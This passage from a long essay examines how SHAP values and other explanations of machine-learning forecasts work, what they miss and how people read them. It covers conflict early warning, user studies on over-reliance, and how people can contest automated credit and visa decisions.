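VIEWS combines dozens of models. To interpret the combined forecast, its team fits a surrogate, a much simpler model that approximates the forecasts using one or two features. In the team's *Technical report presenting the new prediction model* (2022), a surrogate that used only recent deaths reproduced about 91% of the variation in forecasts six months ahead, and 87% at 36 months. Another, which used a democracy score and infant mortality but no conflict history, reproduced about 17%.

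These percentages overlap, so they can add up to more than 100. VIEWS warns on its website that the surrogates' results don't add up to the main forecast, and that they describe the model, not the real world. The 91% is a useful measure of how closely the simple model follows the complex one. But it doesn't show that the complex model uses the feature, because a proxy can help reproduce the forecasts too. A good overall fit can also hide a poor fit in the few peaceful countries where the forecast suddenly rises.

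*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a neural network with part of its explanation built in. The network multiplies each feature by a number called a gate, and training pushes the gates of less useful features towards zero. However, the size of a gate is an unreliable measure of a feature's importance. The next layer multiplies the feature by further weights, so halving the gate and doubling those weights would leave the forecast unchanged.

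Iacus and colleagues add two diagnostics for the features with the largest gates. In one, the removal test, they set a feature's gate to zero and measure how much the error grows without retraining the model, so the result describes the existing model. But they seem to misread the results for Rwanda. They take a score of 0.4 to mean that removing a feature such as child stunting would increase the squared error by 40%. They had rescaled the scores in that chart so that each country's highest is 1, so 0.4 means 40% of the largest effect, which could be a much smaller increase.

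The other diagnostic, elasticity, is meant to show how the forecast responds when a feature rises by 10%. The formula applies the increase to standardized values, which measure distance from the average in standard deviations. Suppose average rainfall is 100 mm with a standard deviation of 20 mm, and a district gets 80 mm. Its standardized value is −1, and multiplying it by 1.1 gives −1.1, or 78 mm. The formula has lowered the rainfall, so someone who reads the result as the effect of more rain would get the direction wrong.

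Some of the features with the largest elasticities are also hard to interpret. In Mexico and Rwanda, forecast deaths responded most strongly to the efficiency of industrial water use, and in Ukraine to life expectancy. Iacus and colleagues describe these as structural features of the countries. As with the news counts and the Global Peace Index, these features could share a trend with deaths by coincidence. Removing the trend or retraining the model on other periods would help to check this.

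In Nigeria, Burkina Faso and Mali, DynAttn's gates for climate features were as large as those for past violence, and sometimes larger, while its gates for slow-moving social and economic features were close to zero. Neither this result nor the West African one refutes the other, although they look like opposites. DynAttn forecasts the number of deaths, not whether communal violence occurs, and the structural features that Iacus and colleagues discuss don't include surveys of trust. A gate also measures something different from a SHAP value. Iacus and colleagues caution that their findings concern prediction, not causes, although they also call climate stress a "first-order driver" of deaths in the region.

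The US State Department asked the Machine Learning for Peace project whether its data could give earlier notice of serious travel warnings. To find out, in *Forecasting High-Level Travel Advisories with Machine Learning for Peace Data*, Soltani, Springman and Wibbels trained a tree ensemble on monthly news-based counts of 20 kinds of political event, using advisories for 60 developing countries. They list the ten features with the greatest effect on forecasts six months ahead. States of emergency, protests, election activity and disasters are consistently among the leading predictors.

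Officials decide when to issue an advisory, so this ranking describes what tends to come before the State Department acts, which may differ from what makes a country dangerous. *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises* (2025), a draft paper by the same researchers, reports that the number of US citizens in a country and the political implications of a warning affect decisions at the margins. Election activity could rank highly because elections lead to violence, or because embassies are more cautious around them.

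### Rare events and familiar predictors

New crises are rare, which makes both forecasts and explanations hard to test. Soltani and colleagues note that conflict onsets make up about 1% of observations in a standard dataset, and that a test period may contain few or none. A model that correctly predicts two years of peace gets an excellent score, but this doesn't show whether it can detect an approaching war. An explanation of its low forecasts is just as hard to judge. *AI for social risk forecasting and explanation*, a discussion paper on PreventionWeb, concludes that machine learning predicts and explains best when there is data on changes in things that happen often.

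Forecasters also have to choose between missing more advisories and raising more false alarms. At a strict setting, the travel advisory model would catch 20 of every 100 new advisories and raise about four false alarms, so about 85% of its alarms would be correct. At a looser setting, it would catch about 50 and raise about 13 false alarms, with precision just below 80%. An office that explains only its alarms would have no explanation for the 50 to 80 advisories the model missed.

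Past violence dominates most of these models, since many conflicts continue or recur. It's a good predictor but an unhelpful explanation, because an official usually already knows that people have been dying in the district. It also can't predict violence in a place that has had none. For this reason, the Italian system leaves out countries with no recorded deaths. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) describes an EU workshop where speakers said machine learning performs worst on new conflicts in previously peaceful societies.

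A large attribution to past violence is also ambiguous. Past violence may cause more violence, through revenge or by spreading to neighbouring areas. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) raises another possibility, that past conflict may be a proxy for relevant conditions that nobody has measured well. For example, an armed group's hidden supply route could cause fighting year after year. SHAP can divide a forecast only among the features the model has, so without data on the route, it would attribute the route's effect to the earlier fighting.

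### Events that nobody records

Conflict datasets rely mostly on news reports, so they include only violence that someone reported and a researcher counted. For Nigeria in 2020, Mittermaier and Gottwick found that ACLED recorded far more violence in the centre and north-east than the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, the other main source. Uppsala focuses on organised groups and requires a minimum level of violence, while ACLED includes more low-level events. Mittermaier and Gottwick chose ACLED because its pattern matched qualitative accounts of the farmer-herder conflict. A forest trained on the Uppsala data would have learned a different pattern, and its SHAP values might have ranked the theories differently.

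Uneven reporting can make SHAP values misleading about conflict even when they describe the model perfectly. Suppose violence occurs in 20% of quarters in every cell, but reporters record it in 90% of those quarters near cities and 40% in remote areas. The recorded rates are then 18% and 8%. If half the cells are remote, a model trained on these records with remoteness as its only input has a base value of 13%, and remoteness has a SHAP value of −5 percentage points in remote cells. An official could conclude that remote areas are safer, even though violence is just as common there and only recorded less often.

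Testing the model on later data won't reveal the error if that data has the same gaps. The model's forecasts will match the recorded violence and score better than forecasts that gave every cell its true risk. In the West African study, the error could affect remoteness in the governance group and night-time light in the base group. Researchers could check for it by taking a sample of remote and accessible cells and comparing ACLED with a source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as household surveys or clinic records.

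Counts of deaths are uncertain too. PRIO lists among its recent work the first cross-country assessment of uncertainty in conflict death estimates, which combines expert judgements with simulations. An analyst could use such estimates to test explanations by drawing several plausible death tolls for each case and recomputing the SHAP values with each toll.

### Few chances to learn from mistakes

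Conflict forecasters get fewer chances to correct themselves than a bank that makes thousands of loans and learns each month which borrowers failed to pay. The West African test covered four quarters of a single year, and a three-year forecast from VIEWS takes three years to check in full.

Successful prevention makes forecasts harder to evaluate. If a ministry responds to a warning and prevents the violence, the forecast looks like a false alarm, and so does any explanation that identified the right danger. To distinguish successful prevention from a false alarm, forecasters would need to know who acted on which warning, and PRIO says that governments rarely tell its team. One recommendation from the EU workshop was to document cases in which early warning and intervention succeeded. Schvitz and colleagues also report that few of the policymakers surveyed for the workshop had adopted AI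 tools, partly because of concerns about data quality, so there may not yet be many cases to document.

### The dispute over long-range prediction

In *Early warning and fundamentals* (2025), ACLED urges the field to "stop pretending we accurately predict conflict". It criticizes forecasts from one to 30 years ahead, especially of new wars. ACLED argues that no model has ever predicted anything surprising about actual conflicts, and that new methods have become a substitute for knowing about the countries concerned. It also suspects that distant forecasts are popular because they distract from not knowing what will happen next week.

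ACLED exempts short-term warnings based on close monitoring, including its own CAST, so it is also defending its own product. But its list of what analysts should watch is a serious challenge to explanations based on standard datasets. The list includes whether someone important has just been fired, which politicians have links to militias, and where the state has forces available. No attribution method can reveal the importance of these things if the model has no data on them.

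PRIO (2025), an announcement of the VIEWS forecasts for 2026, presents the forecasters' case, although it isn't a direct reply. VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. Håvard Hegre, who leads the team, describes the forecasts as "best-estimate scenarios, not certainties" that can help organisations decide where to direct attention and resources.

Seven out of ten is hard to assess without a comparison. Many wars last for years, so repeating the previous year's list might do about as well, but the announcement doesn't include that figure. The forecasters accept much of ACLED's point about surprises. In PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, the VIEWS team writes that researchers have become much better at predicting whether conflicts will continue, but even sophisticated models still fail to predict changes in the number of deaths.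 In the 2022 technical report, forecasts for countries with deaths were typically off by a factor of about three one month ahead and about eight two years ahead.

That accuracy may be enough for choosing which ten countries need a contingency plan, but it is too low for deciding when to evacuate an embassy. ACLED is most concerned with decisions over the next six months to a year, while VIEWS also serves organisations that plan budgets further ahead. Their disagreement is therefore partly about which decisions the forecasts are for.

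A planner might want to know why PRIO's forecast for Sudan more than doubled in a month, to about 4,300 deaths in 2026. That was still fewer than the roughly 7,200 already recorded for 2025. A surrogate based on conflict history can show that the forecast is high because many people have died in Sudan, but it can't divide the increase among all the inputs that changed. SHAP could do that if an analyst used the previous month's inputs as the reference case and kept the model the same. The analyst could then check whether the inputs with the largest attributions reflected new fighting or late reports of old fighting.

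## Presenting explanations to the people who decide

Even after an analyst has computed and checked a SHAP explanation, it may not help the official who sees it make a better decision. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) distinguishes between whether an explanation accurately reflects the model's reasoning and whether people understand that reasoning accurately from it. An explanation has to meet both requirements, but tests of stability and fidelity cover only the first.

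### Liking, trusting, understanding and being right

Studies of explanations measure whether people like a system, trust it, understand it, or make more accurate decisions with it. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but one can improve while another gets worse.

Liking and trust are the easiest to measure, because researchers can ask people about them. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read SHAP-based reports on individual heartbeats. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The survey did not measure whether the cardiologists diagnosed heartbeats better with the reports.

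People can also like a chart they don't understand. The cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* strongly supported SHAP charts and praised the bars and colours for giving a quick overview. Several found the axis labels and units unclear until someone explained them. "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is," one clinician said. Another approved of the chart because the top feature matched their own first guess. Someone who judges charts this way would rate one poorly for exposing a surprising fault in the model.

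Researchers often test people's understanding of a model by asking them to predict its decisions. *CoAX* (2026) used this test with 335 people recruited online, both with and without explanations. Another 165 people failed a simple comprehension check after the tutorial and did not go on to the predictions. They were a third of everyone who took the check. An official who receives a SHAP chart by email gets no tutorial or comprehension check.

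Measuring whether explanations make people's decisions more accurate requires cases with known answers, including some where the model is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better diagnoses when advice came with explanations. But all the advice in that test was correct, so following it more often was bound to improve accuracy.

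### Data scientists who took the charts at face value

Data scientists should understand SHAP more easily than any other audience. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 of them a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five examined it with the SHAP package, and the other six used a generalized additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

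The exercise contained six problems that data scientists often meet at work. In one, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, so the model's predictions jumped at 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed this problem. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user compared average ages in the data, got the same pattern as the chart and concluded, "All's good!" The comparison used the same altered ages, so it could not have revealed the fault.

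Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them scrambled charts, in which the least important features appeared as the most important. Those who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all groups, only 18% gave the model a low rating for readiness and 14% were neutral.

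Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Those who used the additive model answered more questions correctly than the SHAP users and found the work less demanding. This is some evidence for interpretable models, but the two groups used different models and different software, so the explanation method may not account for the whole gap.

### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

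An explanation that makes people more willing to follow a model leads them to accept more of its mistakes as well as more of its correct predictions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. The advice improved people's results, but explaining it did not improve them further. The explanations, which were not SHAP charts, made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

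The two effects can cancel each other out. Suppose a model forecasts whether violence will occur in each of 100 districts and is right about 70 of them. For each district, an official either accepts the forecast or decides the opposite.

| | Forecast alone | Forecast with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right forecast | 60 of 70 | 66 of 70 |
| Accepts a wrong forecast | 14 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
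| Decides correctly | 76 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

The explanation raises the number of forecasts the official accepts from 74 to 86. Researchers surveying trust would probably count that as a success, but the official makes just as many mistakes as before.

High acceptance also occurs among SHAP users. A thesis by Marta Orlowska describes clinicians who judged whether COVID-19 patients needed to stay in hospital. They followed the AI 86% of the time, although only half of its predictions were correct. They also rated SHAP as clearer and more helpful than a decision tree. The compliance rate alone doesn't show that the explanations caused the over-reliance, since the clinicians might have followed unexplained predictions just as often.

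Explanations can also lead people to override recommendations. In an experiment Gallaga describes in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation if its explanation highlighted gender rather than features relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

### What the explanation adds

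The best-known favourable result for SHAP comes from anaesthesia. Lundberg and colleagues built Prescience, which predicts during an operation whether a patient's blood oxygen will fall too low and displays the risk factors behind the prediction (*Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*). In 2018 they reported that anaesthetists who anticipated 15% of these events unaided could anticipate 30% with Prescience. But they compared the whole system with no system, so the predictions alone, without the risk factors, might have produced most of the gain.

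SHAP has become the dominant explanation method in anaesthesia research, according to a review by Wang, Song and Wang (2026), *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*. They also report that hospitals have barely adopted the prediction models at the bedside, and list the lack of prospective trials among the critical gaps.

To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experiment needs a group that sees predictions without one. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) included such a group in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose nine patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The explanations were highlighted areas of medical images, not SHAP values.

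Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar comparison in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with AI predictions, then with both predictions and heat maps. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no AI.

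| Test | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Hospital clinicians, biased models | −11.3 | −9.1 |
| Neurosurgeons | +5.2 | +6.0 |

Nearly all of the benefit and harm came from the predictions. The explanations added only one or two points in each row, and in the last two rows that difference could easily be due to chance.

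The second row is the most worrying because the explanations showed the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians know that bone density doesn't diagnose pneumonia, but too few of them discarded the prediction after seeing the highlighted area. Similarly, in the earlier experiment on dog-breed classifiers, explanations of a faulty model created some doubt but seldom led people to reject it.

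Broader evidence is consistent with this. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* summarises a meta-analysis of more than 300 effect sizes from experiments on people working with AI. On average, neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. The analysis pooled many kinds of explanation, so it is only indirect evidence about SHAP.

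### A direct test of SHAP charts

The most relevant recent experiment is *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026). Its 37 participants included five professional fraud analysts, and 25 of the 37 already knew about Shapley values. Together they reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets covering maternal health, credit, income and card fraud. For each case they saw a risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four largest attributions with short statements such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence.

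The charts came in eight versions, which differed only in how they filled in unknown features. None of the eight measurably improved accuracy. Three clearly raised confidence, and conditional SHAP raised it most, with 58% higher odds of a more confident rating than in the control condition. The rise in confidence was less consistent than Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe, since the increase in odds for marginal SHAP was 11%, which is within the margin of error.

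The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. Its 3,735 reviews come to about 415 per condition if divided evenly among the nine conditions. The version that participants found clearest draws each unknown feature separately from the background data. For someone who would be right 70% of the time without an explanation, the 95% interval for accuracy with that version runs from about 65% to 80%.

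Participants were less confident when the attributions were concentrated in a few features, although researchers often assume such charts are easier to use. None of the standard scores for faithfulness or stability predicted which charts people would find clear. Both results should make developers cautious about choosing a display by computational scores.

Explanations sometimes help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which people classified text with an AI's help. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when the task was to detect deceptive writing, but explanations helped little when the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative. The reanalysis attributes this to the explanations containing little that people hadn't already taken into account. A SHAP chart dominated by recent deaths likewise adds little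 for an official who reads the district's casualty reports every week.

### British officials and AI-assisted intelligence

Security officials have told researchers what they want from AI, but these preferences don't show how well they use it. The main study is *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares intelligence assessments for ministers, commissioned it with the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

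Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a fictional threat to an election, using outputs from an imaginary but technically plausible classification system.

The senior officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to determine their causes. They saw its output as a reason to investigate further, but not as enough on its own to justify high-stakes action. All of them were uncomfortable with models they couldn't interpret, and they wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret. They also scrutinised the AI's output much more closely than they usually scrutinised other intelligence.

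The participants' technical knowledge varied widely. A minority asked how the model had been trained and tested and where it had been used before. They led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One participant, who had not felt confident enough to decide, said, "I know so little about AI." Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a layered format, with an assessment that anyone can read and technical details available on request.

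The officials' distinction between events and causes is sound, for the reasons that apply to any prediction model. But the exercise measured attitudes and could not measure the accuracy of decisions, because the threat was fictional and there was no real outcome to compare them with. There was also no comparison group that received a different explanation or no explanation. Hughes and colleagues mention SHAP as a technique that can help people understand a model, but they did not test it. They also warn that participants may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

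People who express caution in a discussion may still accept a wrong forecast when they are busy. The officials might equally have been too cautious and rejected good warnings. The experiments described above tested data scientists, clinicians, fraud analysts and members of the public, but no intelligence analysts or diplomats. Hughes and colleagues call their subject under-researched. The closest evidence comes from the five fraud analysts, but they see many similar cases and so get far more practice than an official gets with coups or wars.

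### What to put in front of an official

No experiment has established the best way to present SHAP explanations for security decisions. Some practices follow from what SHAP values mean, and others have indirect support.

The first sentence about the attributions should name the comparison group, because the attributions depend on it. In the earlier linear example, recent deaths had an attribution of +38 points when the comparison group was the whole country and −5 when it was neighbouring districts.

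The ranges from reruns and retrained models should also be shown, since a single figure suggests more precision than the method has. Showing this uncertainty is more accurate, but it may not improve decisions, since the meta-analysis found no average benefit from confidence scores.

The word "because" is ambiguous in "the risk is high because of drought", which could describe either the model or the district. "Drought adds 10 points to the model's forecast" describes only the model. This wording also avoids negative numbers. Health professionals in the studies covered by *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a 2026 review, found negative values and decimals confusing and preferred whole-number percentages.

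Officials should write down their own estimate before they see the forecast. Hughes and colleagues warn of anchoring, in which an early AI report of an imminent attack keeps its influence even after human analysts conclude that the risk is lower. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 physicians estimated the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients before seeing an AI's estimates. A written first estimate lets an office see how much the model changed people's estimates and whether the change was in the right direction, though it doesn't guarantee a better final estimate.

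The model's track record may be the most useful addition, because people are poor at spotting its errors case by case. In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' experiment, participants' accuracy fell steeply as the model's score moved further from the truth. Officials can use a record of past forecasts, but not attributions, to estimate how often to expect such errors.

Text may work better than a chart for readers without technical training. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP charts with other explanations among medical students and members of the public. Participants reported better comprehension and more trust with text explanations, and the format often mattered more than the content. These were their own ratings, so the text may have been more persuasive without being better understood.

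### A briefing note for the district

The SHAP chart for the original three-feature district starts at 10% and adds 10 points for drought, 12 for low trust and 28 for recent deaths, to reach 60%. A hurried analyst might caption it "Risk is 60% because of recent deaths, low trust and drought." The note below replaces the chart and the caption. The note's attributions come from the earlier checks on retrained models, but its track record and sources are invented.

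> **Risk of violence in the district, next quarter**
>
> The model puts the chance of violence at 60%, compared with an average forecast of 10% for a national sample of districts. The past year's death toll adds 26 to 30 percentage points to that average, and drought and low trust in local government together add another 21 to 24. We can't say which of the two adds more, because equally good versions of the model rank them differently. These figures describe how the model reached its forecast, not what causes violence in the district or what food aid or a deployment would achieve. Over the past three years, the model gave 40 forecasts between 55% and 65%, and violence followed in 22 of those cases. It also missed outbreaks, giving a chance below 30% for 20 of the 50 that occurred in that time. The death toll comes from news reports, and we have not yet compared it with clinic records. Embassy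 staff last visited the district two months ago and reported rising tension. The annex contains the full chart, its settings and our test results.

The official's own estimate should go on a separate sheet that arrives before the note, because an estimate made after reading "60%" would not be independent. The note uses "because" once, where the analysts explain a limit of their knowledge. The embassy report provides some of the corroboration that the British officials wanted, but it is weaker evidence because the embassy staff had already seen the forecast.

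An office can test such a note on past cases before relying on it. Half of the readers would get only the forecast, and the other half would also get the note. The cases should include some that the model got wrong. A few notes could contain deliberately false attributions. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used this method, shuffling the feature contributions in ten cases without telling the clinicians. If readers are just as confident with the false notes, the notes are reassuring them whether or not the attributions are correct.

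An 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% would require about 1,250 independent decisions per group, and more if the same people make many of them. Few ministries could manage that alone. A simpler check needs only a dozen readers, who each explain in their own words what the 10% refers to and whether the note says that drought causes violence.

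## Giving an affected person grounds to challenge a decision

A briefing note helps an official make a decision. Someone whose loan or visa application has just been refused needs an explanation that gives them grounds to challenge the decision, and they usually have no analyst to help them read it.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish three purposes an explanation might serve. A *justification* defends using the model on everyone it affects, for example with evidence that it is reliable and fair. *Recourse* helps a person get a different result next time, perhaps by telling a visa applicant how much more in savings would be enough. *Contestability* means giving people information they can use to demand that the authority revoke its decision.

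An explanation can serve one of these purposes and fail at the others. Suppose a border officer turns back a traveller because a computer system has confused her with someone of the same name. Evidence that the system is right 99% of the time doesn't help her, and advice on how to get through next time leaves her to fix the system's mistake.

### What makes a decision wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge a decision by the decision-maker's own principles. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't observe the future, so it accepts applicants whose chance of repaying is above some threshold. The decision that the facts support is

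$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(Y=1 \mid x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the applicant's true features, $Y=1$ means that the applicant would repay, $\tau$ is the threshold and 1 means approval. The bank's actual decision uses a model's estimate of the probability and the features in its records, and either could be wrong. If the actual decision differs from $d(x)$, it is *epistemically contestable*. If it differs from what the applicant would really have done, it is *normatively contestable*, which is a stronger complaint but usually impossible to prove in advance.

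Under this definition, applicants only have to show that the bank failed to follow its own values. By design, it excludes objections to the values themselves, so it doesn't help a visa applicant who thinks the rule is unjust.

The two papers also set different standards of evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that should reverse a decision, whereas Huang and Grote require only a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review.

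### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German Credit data. The tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. Most people would expect a larger request to make approval less likely, so the tree seems flawed. It also classified only 68% of held-out applicants correctly, whereas approving everyone would have been correct for 70% of them.

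Even so, the refusal may have been correct, and the mistake may be that the tree would approve the larger loan. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the same problem arises with three kinds of explanation. They assume that the applicant's intuition is right and ask what follows when an explanation conflicts with it. A counterfactual explanation can conflict with the intuition that similar people should get the same decision. Anchors, a method that looks for conditions that almost always fix the model's decision in similar cases, can conflict with a belief about which facts should suffice for approval. Under the conditions of the theorems, both conflicts show that the model makes a wrong decision somewhere near the applicant's case. LIME can conflict with the intuition that more of something should help, but this conflict shows only that the model gets a probability wrong somewhere nearby.

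A version of one of their counterexamples shows why this is not enough. A bank requires a 50% chance of repayment. One applicant has a 20% chance, but the model estimates 40%, so the bank refuses. An almost identical applicant has a 26% chance, but the model estimates 52%, so the bank approves. The first applicant can prove that the bank treats similar people differently, but the bank should have refused both.

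Nearly every model is wrong for some inputs, so such a conflict is weak evidence that a particular decision was wrong. It may still meet Huang and Grote's lower standard. If a bank rejected a loan but would have approved a slightly larger one, it should at least review the decision.

The theorems do not cover SHAP. Freiesleben and colleagues discuss a variant of Shapley values only in a footnote, and argue that it can't reliably establish even a nearby error because it depends heavily on predictions for cases far from the applicant's. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem is based on the same weakness.

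### A correct chart and a wrong income

A hypothetical bank approves anyone who scores at least 70. The score is 36, plus 1 for each £1,000 of income, plus 2 for each year in the current job, minus 8 for each missed payment. One applicant earns £53,000, but a clerk swapped the digits and recorded £35,000, which is also the average income.

| Feature | Bank's record | Average applicant | SHAP value |
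|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £35,000 | £35,000 | 0 |
| Years in current job | 7 | 6 | +2 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | −8 |

The average score is 75, so the applicant gets 69 and the bank refuses. With the right income, the score would be 87.

The SHAP values describe the model accurately, but they draw the applicant's attention to the missed payments, which really happened, and away from income, whose bar has zero length. Someone who really earns £35,000 and has the same job history and missed payments would get the same bars. Rerunning SHAP or retraining the model would not expose the income error, because neither would change the applicant's record. The applicant may notice the error if the chart prints the recorded values beside the bars, but a plain list of the bank's records would reveal it just as well.

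Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that people see the data used about them and get *what-if access*, meaning a limited number of chances to enter other values and see the model's output. The applicant in the example would see £35,000 in the data, enter £53,000 and get 87. That result, with payslips to prove the true figure, is a strong case for reversing the decision. This case depends on the model being right when its data is right, but a bank that uses the model to refuse people can hardly deny that.

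They propose two other kinds of evidence. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose a bank could have trained any of 100 such models, and 60 would refuse an applicant while 40 would approve. Either way, at least 40 of the models are wrong about this applicant, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. This does not mean the refusal itself has a 40% chance of being wrong, because if refusal is correct, the mistaken models are the 40 that approve. The split shows the bank's data are not enough to determine the right decision, which is a good reason to have a person review the refusal but not enough to reverse it.

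An affected person can also challenge a decision with evidence the model never considered, such as dated drafts from a student whom a cheating detector has accused. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, but it fails for thresholds other than 50%. Suppose a bank requires an 80% chance of repayment and approves a group whose members each have an 81% chance. About 19% of those decisions are wrong. New evidence then splits the group into halves with chances of 79% and 83%. The bank must now refuse the first half, most of whom would have repaid, and the share of wrong decisions across the whole group rises to about 48%. The student should still be able to submit the drafts, but the reason has to be fairness to the individual rather than this proof.

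### Letting people choose their own counterfactuals

The bank in the example could give several true counterfactual explanations. The applicant would have been approved with an income of £36,000, with six more months in the same job, or with one fewer missed payment. Only the statement about income would reveal the clerk's mistake, because the applicant knows they already earn £53,000.

Huang and Grote make the same point with a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. They conclude that it would be better to ask applicants to confirm their records, and say this guarantees that any error will be found. That is too optimistic, because people overlook mistakes and a traveller may not know what a security database should contain.

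Counterfactuals are more useful for exposing discrimination. If a rejected job applicant would have got an interview had she been white, with everything else the same, Huang and Grote think this alone is enough to contest the decision. But changing one feature at a time can miss discrimination, because a model might reject her as a white woman and as a black man, and accept her only as a white man. Testing every combination of changes to ten yes-or-no features takes 1,023 queries. Even a test that finds nothing doesn't clear the employer, since a model can use postcode as a proxy for race, and changing race alone would then have no effect.

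Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people choose and test several counterfactuals of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the subject. The number of queries has to be limited, because enough of them could reveal private data or let someone reconstruct the model. Huang and Grote argue from examples, so it remains unknown how often people would find useful evidence within such a limit. The loan applicant would need only one query, but would first have to suspect that the income figure was wrong. Showing people their records before they use any queries would help them notice such errors.

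### Is challenging a SHAP chart the same as challenging the model?

Leonelli (2026) writes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, "Challenging a LIME or SHAP explanation is not challenging the model." Leonelli argues that these methods approximate a model from outside and have no formal relationship to its reasoning, so they don't give people a specific step to dispute.

That premise is too strong for exact SHAP values, which are calculated from the model's own outputs. Because the loan model is linear, an applicant can work out from the chart and the averages that each missed payment lowers the score by 8 points, and an objection that this is too harsh is an objection to the model itself.

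Leonelli is right that winning an argument about the chart may achieve nothing. Suppose the applicant shows that the bank used an unsuitable comparison group and makes it recalculate the SHAP values. The bars change, but the score is still 69 and the refusal stands. To reverse the refusal, the applicant has to find something wrong with the record, the model or the threshold, or bring new evidence.

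For decisions that involve large language models, Leonelli proposes passing the reasoning through a Bayesian network, an explicit diagram of how facts affect one another's probabilities. Experts would specify the network in advance, and the reasoning would be easier to challenge because an affected person could dispute a particular link. Leonelli acknowledges that translating ordinary language into the network's variables is an unsolved problem. The network also would not prevent the clerk's mistake, since it would still use the wrong income of £35,000 if given that figure.

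### When the bank chooses the explanation

Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want the right answer. A bank, for example, loses money when it refuses someone who would have repaid, so it has a reason to welcome a correction. But Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that interests often conflict, and they cite Bordt, Finck and colleagues' *Post-hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). That paper examines cases where the party that made the decision also supplies the explanation, and so chooses the method and its settings.

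The bank could use this freedom without giving any false numbers. If it compared the applicant with otherwise typical people who had missed two payments on average, the base value would be 67, and the SHAP values would be 0 for income, +2 for years in the job and 0 for missed payments. The chart would show nothing counting against the applicant, even though the bank had refused them. In general, whoever controls the model or its data can make the attributions look harmless.

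Counterfactuals leave the bank the same freedom to choose what it discloses, since it could mention only the six extra months in the job. A border agency has even less reason to help, because it loses little when it turns back a harmless traveller. An independent body could reduce the problem by fixing the settings before any decisions and letting applicants choose the queries. Freiesleben and colleagues do not settle who should provide the evidence or who should mediate.

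### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain decisions based solely on automated processing. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what explanation they can demand. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested her credit was very good.

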